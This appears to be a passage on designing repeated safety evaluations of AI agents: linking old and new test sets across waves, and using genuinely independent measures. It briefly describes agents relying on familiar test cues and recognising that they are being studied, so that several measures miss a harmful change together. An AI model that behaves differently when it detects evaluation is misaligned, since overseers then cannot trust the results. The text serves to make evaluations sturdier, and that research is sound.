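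Varying the tests makes it harder for an agent to rely on one familiar cue. But if every wave uses new tests, a change in the score may only mean that the new tests are easier or harder. Evaluators can correct for this by running both the old and new tests in the same wave. Suppose agents act safely in 80% of the old tests at wave 1 and 84% at wave 2. At wave 2 they also take the new tests and score 75%, and at wave 3 they take only the new tests and score 71%. The scores rose four points on the old tests and then fell four points on the new ones, so the estimated change from wave 1 to wave 3 is zero. Comparing 80% with 71% directly would suggest a decline of nine points. Each wave used to link two sets of tests adds some sampling error, and the calculation assumes that both sets respond to drift in the same way.

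Researchers can also combine several measures. Tagliabue and Dung argue that if independent measures agree across many conditions, the most plausible explanation is that they all measure the same thing. But the measures may not be independent, because a survey, a behavioural test and an activation reading may all use the same weights, similar prompts and the same judge. Suppose each would miss a harmful change 30% of the time. If their failures were unrelated, all three would miss it in 0.3³, or 2.7%, of cases. But if the agent recognises the study in 20% of cases and all three measures then fail together, they will all miss the change at least 20% of the time. Using scores from real work, private questions and a judge from another company would give more independent measures than building three tests from the same scenarios.
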